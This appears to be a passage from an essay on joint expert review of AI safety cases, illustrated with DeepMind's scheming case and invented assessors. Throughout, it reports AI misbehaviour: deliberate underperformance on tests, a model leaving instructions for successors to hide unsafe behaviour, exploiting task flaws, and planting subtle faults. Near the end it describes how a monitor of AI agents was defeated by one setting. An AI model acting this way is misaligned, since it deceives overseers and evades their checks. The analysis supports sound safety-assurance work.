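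| 5. Rank the list | The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk | The same study, which concerned forecasts and not a safety case |
| 6. Discuss and commission tests | IDEA, SSHAC, adversarial collaboration | None found |
| 7. Check a sample of agreed points | A response to a weakness of court procedure | None found |
| 8. Take private final verdicts | Delphi, IDEA | None found |
| 9. Publish, with dissents and residual doubts | Assurance 2.0, METR's reviews | METR publishes its remaining objections |

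DeepMind's scheming safety case is a good example for a joint review because outsiders have already searched it for faults. The findings below come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, but the three assessors, their opinions and their numbers are invented. Assessor A builds tests of what AI models can do, B is a railway safety engineer, and C studies scheming.

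Readers could learn little about current models from the assessors' verdict. METR concluded that the internal agents it assessed in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", though not to make them highly robust.

### Fixing the claim and sharing the evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around safety claims that outsiders can try to verify or falsify. DeepMind's top-level claim would need some work first. As worded, the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Elsewhere in the same paper DeepMind calls the model "almost certainly incapable", and its argument covers only harm through scheming. A disaster that the model caused by misunderstanding its instructions might refute the claim while leaving the argument untouched. Before the assessors start,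 the facilitator and DeepMind could agree on a narrower version:

> For the next four months, Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to cause severe harm through scheming in internal deployment.

They would also write down the decision that depends on the claim, such as whether staff may use the model as a coding agent. The six reviewers thought of 14 reasons DeepMind might have published the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The purpose matters because a gap that is minor in a research template could invalidate a case for deployment.

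In this example, DeepMind leaves "severe harm" and "internal deployment" undefined, as it did in the published case, so both terms go on the disagreement list.

Every assessor then gets the same frozen version of the case and the same supporting files. The six reviewers list what a developer should provide, including the prompts and tools used in each test, the reasons for each pass mark, examples of failures, and proof that the promised controls were in place. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report each test's exact setup and budget and how they checked that the result was valid. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues for common reporting principles so that readers can compare different evaluators' results.

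Equal access will often be hard to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. If the three reviewed a safety case together and only METR could read some of the evidence, the facilitator should record this so that nobody mistakes a difference in access for a difference in judgment.

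Assessors should also be able to stop a review early. The six reviewers say that, with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found at the outset and asked for the missing information, instead of spending time reconstructing it.

### Writing the first verdicts

Working alone, each assessor now writes down a provisional probability that the claim is true, their reasons for it, and a list of doubts. The six reviewers recommend that assessors also decide which parts of the case are weakest before reading the developer's view. DeepMind published its list of defeaters alongside its argument, so the facilitator would have to remove the list and hand it out later.

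The six did something close to this. Each noted doubts and recorded whether the case seemed complete, and it was clear to them that it wasn't. Their combined first notes already contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail, which is a good sign for the first step. But people with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance found more, which suggests that a panel of beginners would find few problems.

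In the example, A accepts the case, and B and C reject it.

### The disagreement list

The facilitator compiles the list from these documents, and each assessor confirms that it states their position fairly. Defeaters from AI systems can join it at this stage. Each entry has the following fields:

- **Claim:** one neutral sentence, with a label that shows where the claim sits in the safety case.
- **Positions:** what each assessor thinks, how confident they are, and why.
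- **Kind of dispute:** definition, fact, inference or acceptable risk.
- **Consequence:** which other claims lose their support if this one fails.
- **Resolution:** what would settle the dispute, and what it would cost.
- **Status:** open, settled, upheld, dismissed, or accepted as a residual doubt, with the name of whoever decided.

The label comes from the six reviewers, who numbered each defeater after the claim it attacked and often suggested a remedy. A developer can answer an itemised list point by point. METR (2025) sent OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group 17 recommendations about OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. A disagreement list also shows who on the panel holds each view, unlike a single assessor's recommendations.

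Who can resolve a dispute depends on what it is about. A dispute about a definition needs a decision about wording, and a dispute about facts needs evidence. In a dispute about inference, people agree on the evidence but not on what follows from it. A dispute about acceptable risk needs someone with the authority to accept the risk.

Here is a shortened list for the DeepMind case:

| Question | A | B | C | Kind | What might settle it |
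|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would severe harm need top human-level stealth? | Yes, under DeepMind's oversight | No | Yes, for now | Fact | An exercise with planted faults |
| Do the test results carry over to deployment? | Probably | Probably not | Yes, if the model was trying | Inference | Repeating the tests on the full system |
| Does possible deliberate underperformance undermine the results? | No | Not much | Yes | Inference, since all agree that DeepMind did not exclude it | Special tests and training records, or perhaps nothing |
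| What is "severe harm"? | Over $1 billion or 100 deaths | Much less than that | No firm view | Definition and acceptable risk | A decision by the board |
| What is "internal deployment"? | Use within DeepMind | Use across Google | Either, if DeepMind says which | Definition | An answer from DeepMind |

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that AI evaluations commonly assume that the evaluators have considered all the important threats, that their tasks measure the right ability, and that they have drawn out what the model can really do. The disputes about stealth, deployment and underperformance correspond to these three assumptions. A facilitator could therefore use the paper as a checklist and ask why a list omits one of them.

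### What the outside reviewers found

DeepMind argues that severe harm would need great stealth, on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. DeepMind labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the six reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. To counter the premise, they cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which ordinary controls failed to stop a faulty update sent through a privileged channel.

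CrowdStrike's accident may be relevant to the claim about sabotage, because a reviewer looking at a faulty update may be unable to tell whether someone made the fault on purpose. To avoid detection, a saboteur might need only to look careless. A could still object that CrowdStrike's fault was an accident, but a better objection is that companies release huge numbers of updates and very few cause a disaster, so most attempts at sabotage might fail. The six reviewers also mention a case closer to scheming, in which a trader at the bank Société Générale deliberately hid trades that led to losses of about €4.9 billion in 2008.

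The reviewers also argue that the deployment might make harmful actions easier to hide. A model that can take many steps could combine harmless-looking ones into a harmful sequence without any single step alerting a monitor. It could also slightly weaken a safety tool while working on the tool's code, leaving a gap that a more capable successor could later exploit.

The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They considered two of the five stealth tasks really informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to get prohibited content past a monitor. A model could fail a third task, which involves breaking rules over a long period, simply because it plans badly.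 The reviewers divided the deployed system into 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind mainly tested one of them, the language model.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested. Even raising the limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) can change a result considerably. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A low score under a small token limit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

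Deliberate underperformance, which DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out, is harder to settle. The reviewers consider DeepMind's reasoning circular, because a model with even modest strategic awareness would be able to fail tests of that awareness on purpose and would have a reason to. A might reply that failing convincingly takes skill, and that a model this poor at hiding things would probably give itself away. This is plausible, but it assumes that the model's poor results reflect a real lack of skill, which is the point in dispute.

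OpenAI reports that Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when led to believe that high scores might trigger "unlearning" or block its deployment. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison runs. A result like this would reassure A, but C could argue that a model might behave well because it recognises the test.

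The comparison runs are still valuable. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK institute criticised many scheming tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. This criticism applies equally to tests that seem to clear models of scheming, though commentators mostly used it against tests that seem to catch them. Apollo Research suggests also examining the training run, including earlier versions of the model and its reward signals. If a model's stealth scores suddenly fell during training while its related abilities kept improving, C would have something specific to investigate.

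The board has to choose a threshold for "severe harm", because there is no agreed one. The six reviewers based theirs partly on New York's RAISE Act, which they summarise as covering death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. They also used a British security scale on which severe harm begins at 101 deaths. An incident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic by the New York definition but would fall below the reviewers' own threshold of 100 deaths.

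DeepMind could clarify "internal deployment" with a short reply, and the answer affects almost everything else. If the model works across Google, it might affect Android and Chrome, which the reviewers say have 3.8 billion users each. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The definition of "internal" should therefore specify the teams, tools, permissions and monitoring, as well as the location.

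### Choosing what to examine first

The facilitator should ask for definitions first, because they take little effort to provide and other disputes depend on them. For the remaining disputes, the assessors can estimate how much each possible test would change their minds.

Assessor A might give a probability of 0.8 to the claim that Gemini is not stealthy enough to cause severe harm in deployment, while assessor B gives it 0.4. They could repeat the stealth tasks, giving the model the tools and memory it would have in deployment. The test passes if the model still does worse than the human testers.

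| | Now | Chance of a pass | After a pass | After a fail | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The expected change is the average size of the move, in either direction:

- A: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15
- B: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24

The facilitator can also check the numbers for consistency, because each assessor's possible later probabilities should average to their present one. For A, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches A's present probability. An assessor who expects the test to raise their confidence on average should raise it now.

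The gap between A and B is 0.4. It would shrink to 0.2 after a pass and 0.3 after a fail. Since they disagree about how likely a pass is, they also expect different amounts of narrowing:

- A: 0.4 − (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.175
- B: 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.14

The average is about 0.16. If the test takes one week and the panel wants the most narrowing per week, the test should come before a two-week test that would narrow another gap by 0.24.

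But ranking tests by expected narrowing alone can mislead, because agreement is not the purpose of the review. If the board required a probability of at least 0.65, A and B would both accept the claim after a pass (0.9 and 0.7) and both reject it after a fail (0.5 and 0.2). If the board required 0.95, they would both reject the claim after either result, so the test could not affect the decision. A real safety case will often need a standard at least that high. The facilitator should therefore discard any test that could not change a verdict, then rank the rest by expected narrowing and cost.

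A and B also disagree about the test itself. By Bayes' rule, their numbers mean that A thinks a pass is 2.25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while B thinks it is 3.5 times as likely. They should find out why they differ before anyone runs the test. Perhaps A has noticed a weakness in the tasks that B has missed.

### Discussing the list and running the tests

The assessors discuss the entries in order of rank. As in an SSHAC study, everyone should know whether a speaker is defending a method or judging it. When a dispute needs a test, the assessors who disagree design it together and sign a statement of what each result would mean.

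They also need to agree in advance on which results to count. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that the earlier GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours, then reduced this to about 6 hours after excluding successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the task. If A and B left this until afterwards, each could choose the rule that suited their side.

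In the example, the stealth tasks on the full system come back as a pass. A is now at 0.9 and B at 0.7. Both are above the assumed standard of 0.65, so B withdraws the objection about deployment.

The panel also tests whether severe harm would need great stealth. Staff with ordinary skills submit 50 changes to internal code, each with a planted fault that would be dangerous in a real system. The usual reviewers catch 47, a miss rate of 6%. A considers this good evidence for DeepMind's premise, but B points out that a model could try repeatedly.

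Both have a point, and the right conclusion depends on what happens after a reviewer catches a fault. If DeepMind suspends the model after a single catch, the model has a 6% chance of getting a fault through before someone catches one. If reviewers treat each fault as an ordinary bug and the model stays in use, it has a 71% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts (1 − 0.94²⁰, assuming independent attempts). The exercise has therefore replaced a vague argument about stealth with a specific question about how DeepMind responds to a caught fault, though it doesn't settle whether either figure is acceptable.

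### Checking some points of agreement

Before the final verdicts, the facilitator should choose some claims that all the assessors accept and ask someone new to check them against the original evidence, to catch mistakes the assessors share.

A good candidate in the DeepMind case is its set of 11 tasks testing situational awareness. The six reviewers found that nine of them were versions of a single problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish without changing a configuration file. They estimated that there were about three distinct tests. Three busy assessors might all accept 11 as a reasonable number without noticing this overlap.

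A random sample can easily miss such a mistake. If the assessors agree on 40 claims and one is wrong, a sample of eight has a 20% chance of including it. With four wrong claims, the chance of including at least one is about 61%. Even then, the checker has to recognise the mistake. It makes sense to check every agreed claim that the conclusion heavily depends on, and to sample randomly from the rest so that nobody can predict which ones will go unchecked. If the sample turns up a serious error, the panel should check more claims before it votes.

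The facilitator should also return to the assessors' first notes. When the six reviewers did this at the end of their project, they found a few significant doubts they had not developed. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that the argument treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.

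### Three ways to combine the findings

After the discussion, A still accepts the case. B thinks the model could cause severe harm without being as stealthy as top humans. C thinks it would need that level of stealth, but doesn't trust the tests because the model might have underperformed on them. This example leaves out situational awareness for simplicity.

| | Severe harm would need this stealth | The tests show that the model lacks it | Verdict on the case |
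|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Accepts | Adequate |
| B | Rejects | Accepts | Inadequate |
| C | Accepts | Rejects | Inadequate |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Inadequate |

Majority voting gives two incompatible answers here. A majority accepts each claim that the case needs, but a majority also rejects the case. Either result could be reported accurately on its own, so a developer could cite the votes on the claims and a critic could cite the votes on the verdict.

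Averaging the assessors' probabilities avoids this contradiction, but it hides the reasons for doubt. It also gives odd results when the standard is high. If the required average is 95%, an assessor who is 88% confident can block three who are each 97% confident, even without a specific objection. With a lower standard, three confident assessors can outweigh one who has found a real fault.

The remaining rule is to let any upheld objection stand until the developer answers it. This rule fits a safety case best, because the developer needs every essential claim to hold. The six reviewers apply the same principle in their counter-case about DeepMind's tests, where they give six arguments and say that any one, if strong enough, would be sufficient.

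But assessors also raise bad objections. If four assessors each have an independent 10% chance of raising a false fatal objection to a sound case, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of reviews of sound cases. With ten assessors, the figure is 65%. Without someone to judge the objections, larger panels would block more sound cases.

For a rough comparison, assume that a flawed case has one fatal fault, which each of four assessors has an independent 50% chance of finding. Assume also that adjudicators dismiss 80% of false objections and uphold 95% of correct ones:

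| Rule | Sound cases rejected | Fatal faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the four assessors must object | 0.4% | 31% |
| Any objection blocks the case | 34% | 94% |
| Any objection that the adjudicators uphold blocks the case | 8% | 89% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. A majority vote does badly when a fault is easy to miss, and adjudication removes most false alarms while rejecting few real faults. How well adjudication works depends on the adjudicators.

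### Who decides whether an objection stands?

The developer has a strong interest in dismissing objections, so it should be able to answer or concede an objection but not rule on it. A vote among the assessors would bring back majority rule, and the voters would include those who had missed the fault. If the facilitator decided which objections survive, they would gain a hidden vote on the verdict. A board of directors can decide what risk to accept, but few boards could judge whether a concealment task measures stealth.

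A better arrangement divides the work by the kind of dispute. The developer and the facilitator revise disputed definitions, and the assessors check the new wording. Agreed tests settle factual disputes where possible. Two or three technical adjudicators who took no part in the assessment rule on disputed inferences and on factual disputes that no test has settled. The board or a regulator decides what risk is acceptable.

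Anthropic gives two criteria for outside evaluators that would also suit adjudicators. They need expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and they should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Finding people who meet both criteria won't be easy in such a small field. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though it receives access and computing credit from AI companies. The assessors and the developer could each remove a name from a list of candidates before the review begins, when nobody yet knows which objections will matter.

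The developer has the burden of proof, so when adjudicators can't tell whether its answer to an objection is sufficient, they should uphold the objection if it is specific and well supported, but not if it raises a mere possibility. They would give written reasons, and an assessor who disagreed could say so in the final report.

In the example, the adjudicators uphold B's objection because DeepMind has not shown that a caught fault would lead to anything more than a correction. DeepMind could respond with a rule that suspends the model and starts an investigation. The case would then rely partly on a control and not only on the model's inability, so DeepMind would have to rewrite it. C's objection stays open because the available tests can't rule out underperformance, but C has no positive evidence of it. The adjudicators therefore pass the objection to the board as a residual doubt.

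### Final verdicts and the published report

After the tests and rulings, each assessor privately gives a final probability and verdict on the updated case. Anyone who has changed their mind explains why. The six reviewers suggest that assessors make their own estimate of the residual risk before reading the developer's, so they should submit these forms before DeepMind presents its estimate.

In the example, B and C still find the original case inadequate. A now agrees that DeepMind needs the new suspension rule, but thinks the underperformance problem is too unlikely to justify blocking the model. If DeepMind makes the change and the assessors accept the revised argument, the board must still decide, regardless of the votes, whether to accept C's doubt in writing or refuse approval.

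The published report should contain the exact claim, what each assessor could see, the first and final verdicts, and the list of disagreements with the ruling on each. It should print dissents in the dissenters' own words. For each remaining doubt, it should name the person or body that accepted the risk and give their reasons.

Developers may resist this. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, according to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October 2026 over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but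 does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

A joint review with both old and new evaluators could end with some of them free to publish and others needing permission. The panel should agree on one set of publication terms before it sees any evidence, while the developer doesn't know whether the findings will be embarrassing. The developer could redact secrets, but the report would still show every verdict, the number of upheld objections and where each redaction was made. If a redacted passage contained the main reason for a dissent, the panel should state that in the report. The board and any regulator should receive the full text.

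## Under what conditions would joint review fail?

Joint review can fail even if the facilitator follows every step. All the assessors may miss the same fault. One of them may find it but have no right to tell the others, or the whole panel may explain it clearly to a developer that proceeds anyway. A better procedure would prevent some of these failures, while others depend on contracts, money and law.

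### Faults that everyone misses

Suppose each of four assessors misses 40% of the flaws in a safety case. If their misses are independent, all four miss a given flaw with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws lie where nobody looks, so every assessor misses them. Each assessor still misses 40% of flaws overall, which means missing a share m of the other flaws, where

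0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × m = 0.4.

This gives m = 0.25. Individually the assessors are as good as before, but the probability that all four miss a flaw is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.203,

or about 20%. Enlarging the panel hardly helps:

| Number of assessors | All miss a flaw, if misses are independent | All miss a flaw, if a fifth of flaws lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
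| 4 | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 20.0% |

One extra assessor with an unusual background would help more than four extra of the usual kind. Even if that person found only half of the flaws in the blind spot and nothing else, the figure would fall from 20% to about 10%.

A list of disagreements cannot contain an error that all the assessors share, and comparing their findings may make the review look more complete than it is. Suppose a safety case has 100 flaws, and two assessors who tend to miss the same flaws each find 60, with 45 in common. The animal-counting method used earlier on AI-generated defeaters would estimate the total at 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The assessors have found 75 between them, so the facilitator would think five flaws remained when the actual number was 25.

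Shared errors are more likely when all the evidence comes from one developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, gives an example. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which it was then much less likely to monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Four assessors working from Anthropic's documents would probably all have missed it for the same reason.

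Joint review can fail when every assessor relies on the developer's own tests and those tests are flawed. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. If every member of a panel had accepted those results, discussion would not have exposed the mistake.

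Shared tools can also cause shared errors. When METR and Redwood investigated the real Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. Assessors who give the same transcripts to the same agents may all receive the same wrong summary.

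The planted-fault test suggested earlier for AI critics could also reveal a shared blind spot in a human panel. Suppose the old safety case contains 50 planted faults. If each of the four assessors independently misses 40% of them, about one fault should go unnoticed by the whole panel. If about ten do, the assessors' errors are strongly correlated. The person planting the faults should come from a different field, or the faults will be in places the assessors already check. The test only detects blind spots that someone else can imagine, so a panel can use it to reduce shared blind spots but not to show that none remain.

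### Nimrod XV230: three organisations, one unchecked hazard

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. The design flaws behind the fire had gone unnoticed for years.

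Three organisations handled the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, but gave the others the impression that it had completed the work. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team then classed the risk from the duct as tolerable.

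On paper, three organisations had checked the hazard, but nobody had examined it properly. Each organisation had a reason to relax. BAE's work would go to an independent adviser, the project team had that adviser's approval, and the adviser was dealing with an experienced manufacturer. Haddon-Cave also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

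Joint review would have made this harder. An adviser who has to give a separate verdict with reasons can't easily avoid reading the case, and the open hazards alone would have given the assessors enough to discuss. But everyone assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, so that assumption would not have appeared on a list of disagreements. METR's agreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 rested partly on a similar argument, that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about harm that occurs only under rare conditions.

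A facilitator can detect this kind of mutual reliance by asking each assessor which original records they opened and what they took on trust. If every assessor says someone else checked a claim, nobody has checked it. For every claim that the conclusion depends on, the report should name an assessor who compared it with the original evidence, which would largely fix the problem.

### Assessors who cannot compare what they know

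OpenAI's embedded pilot shows how unequal terms could obstruct a joint review. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says that OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

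The terms for Transluce are different. Its staff will see at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought and safety case documentation. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. But because it isn't allowed to publish results about internal-only models, the public might not learn about some of the most important results. OpenAI has disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour. If Transluce found something similar in an internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the board's oversight committee, but not the public.

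The published terms for Transluce don't specify whether it may discuss confidential findings with the other assessors. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a week during training. Apollo now doubts that OpenAI would have detected subversion, but Transluce doesn't know about the monitor and has no such doubt. If Apollo can't explain its doubt, the disagreement list will include both positions but only Transluce's reasons, and Transluce may conclude that Apollo is just being cautious.

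Critics mostly object to how little the assessors can see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what employees say to one another. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

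OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a good reason for the terms to vary in a first pilot, but it doesn't explain why they fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised two months earlier.

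Giving assessors different access can sometimes help a joint review, because assessors who all see the same files are more likely to share a blind spot. But it can also lead them to disagree merely because they have seen different evidence. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a common set of evidence and let each assessor look for more and share it with the panel. Developers may resist because each extra reader could leak information. Channel NewsAsia mentions this concern in its report on the METR and Redwood pilot, where AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Letting assessors exchange evidence only on the developer's premises and devices would reduce this risk.

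The facilitator can measure how much confidentiality limits the joint review by counting the entries on the disagreement list where an assessor gives a position but withholds the reason. One or two such entries may be tolerable, but if the main dispute is among them, the assessors are in effect conducting parallel reviews, even though they meet. A clause in each assessor's contract that allows confidential evidence to be shared within the panel would fix this, but only if the developer agrees to it.

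### Employees who stop talking

In October 2026 three former OpenAI safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, accused the company of firing them on pretexts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that she lost her job for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

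OpenAI denies that it fires people for raising concerns. It said the three safety researchers it dismissed had each violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said an internal investigation had confirmed the violations. The three had published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion with them. In an internal memo, one of OpenAI's research leaders strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

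It is unclear from these accounts who is right, but the dismissals could make other employees more guarded either way. Someone who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he communicated with METR has a reason to tell METR less. If OpenAI's account is right, the company could reassure staff by writing down exactly what they may discuss with assessors. Written rules would not be enough if the researchers' account is right, because the company could find another reason to dismiss someone.

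Assessors may have trouble noticing that employees are holding back. Signs would include staff answering every direct question but never volunteering a problem, a rising number of declined interviews, or several people giving the same answer in the same words. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. However, the legal protections they propose are mainly for evaluators, while the OpenAI dispute concerns the people who talk to evaluators. A panel could ask for similar protection for its contacts, such as a rule requiring the developer to give its oversight committee written reasons before dismissing one. This would make an unfair dismissal harder to hide, though it would not prevent one.

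### Money and the next invitation

The main assessors take steps to avoid financial conflicts of interest. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for the OpenAI pilot. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and says it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. The possibility of an acquisition makes Goodfire's position more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may attract another offer.

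Even unpaid assessors depend on the developer for access and computing resources, and they can't do the next review unless they are invited back. Choosing whom to reinvite can also bias a panel, even if every assessor reports honestly. Suppose five strict assessors each reject 60% of borderline cases, and five lenient ones each reject 20%. If the developer invites back only those who accepted its last case, two strict assessors and four lenient ones remain on average, and the panel's average rejection rate falls from 40% to 33%. After another round, it falls to 28%.

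An outsider could notice this only by knowing which assessors the developer invited, which it did not invite back, and what each concluded. Publishing that record would be an easy first step. A stronger remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the panel from a pool of qualified assessors, and to pay any who need paying from a fund that all developers contribute to.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and restricting their later moves to the developer or its rivals. In the United States, some senior bank examiners may not accept pay from an institution they supervised until one year after they leave the job. But rotation requires new people to learn the developer's systems, and cooling-off periods like this one make recruitment harder. Charnock and colleagues argue that in such a small field, disclosing and managing conflicts is likely to be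 more practical than excluding everyone with a connection to a developer. This is probably right for now, although disclosing a bias does not remove it.

### Too little time

Outside reviewers have had anything from no access to more than 20 working days before a release. On a 20-day schedule, a panel that took two weeks over its first verdicts, as METR did over its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report, would have ten working days left to compile the disagreement list, run a test or two, and settle the remaining objections. On a five-day schedule, it could not finish the first verdicts. A hurried panel will probably skip the tests and discussion first, since everyone can still submit a verdict without them, but the assessors would then be reviewing the safety case in parallel rather than jointly.

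METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited assessors' time and access can be. The researchers originally had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data. Their findings were still valuable, but two days would be a poor basis for judging a whole safety case.

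Time pressure is easy to spot because the disagreement list will contain tests that the assessors agreed on but never ran. The best remedy is to begin earlier. Apollo has argued that evaluators can examine intermediate versions of a model during training, so the work need not delay a release. It has also suggested that early pilots could start with tests that the evaluator writes and the developer runs. Charnock and colleagues go further and propose embedding assessors in the company continuously. A panel would then already know the systems when the safety case arrived, though long contact with the staff might make its members less critical. To counter this, Charnock and colleagues suggest that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings.

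### Who chooses the questions

A developer that controls the scope of a review can influence the outcome without altering any evidence. METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. A narrow scope makes sense for a pilot with few staff, but it may exclude the question that matters most, however carefully the panel examines the others.

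The facilitator could keep a second list of doubts that fall outside the agreed scope, recording who excluded each one and why. If the most serious doubts are on that list, the board should know before it reads the verdict. The list would also show readers what the assessors did not examine. The developer could still refuse to widen the scope, and without access the assessors may never learn enough to raise some of the doubts that belong on the list.

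A similar problem can arise in the report. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that someone wants to leave out of a summary because it did no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. Each assessor should therefore be able to have a point included in the report even if the others think it unimportant.

### Agreement under pressure and disagreement without end

Private final verdicts protect assessors from pressure during the meeting, but not between meetings. An assessor may give in because a senior colleague controls who gets the next job, or because everyone wants to finish soon. The facilitator can look for signs of this by comparing each assessor's first and final verdicts and reading the reasons for any change. If every change is towards the majority and the reasons are vague, the facilitator should suspect that the assessors have tired of arguing. The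 facilitator could then ask an outsider to interview those who changed their verdicts, and print their original reasons in the report.

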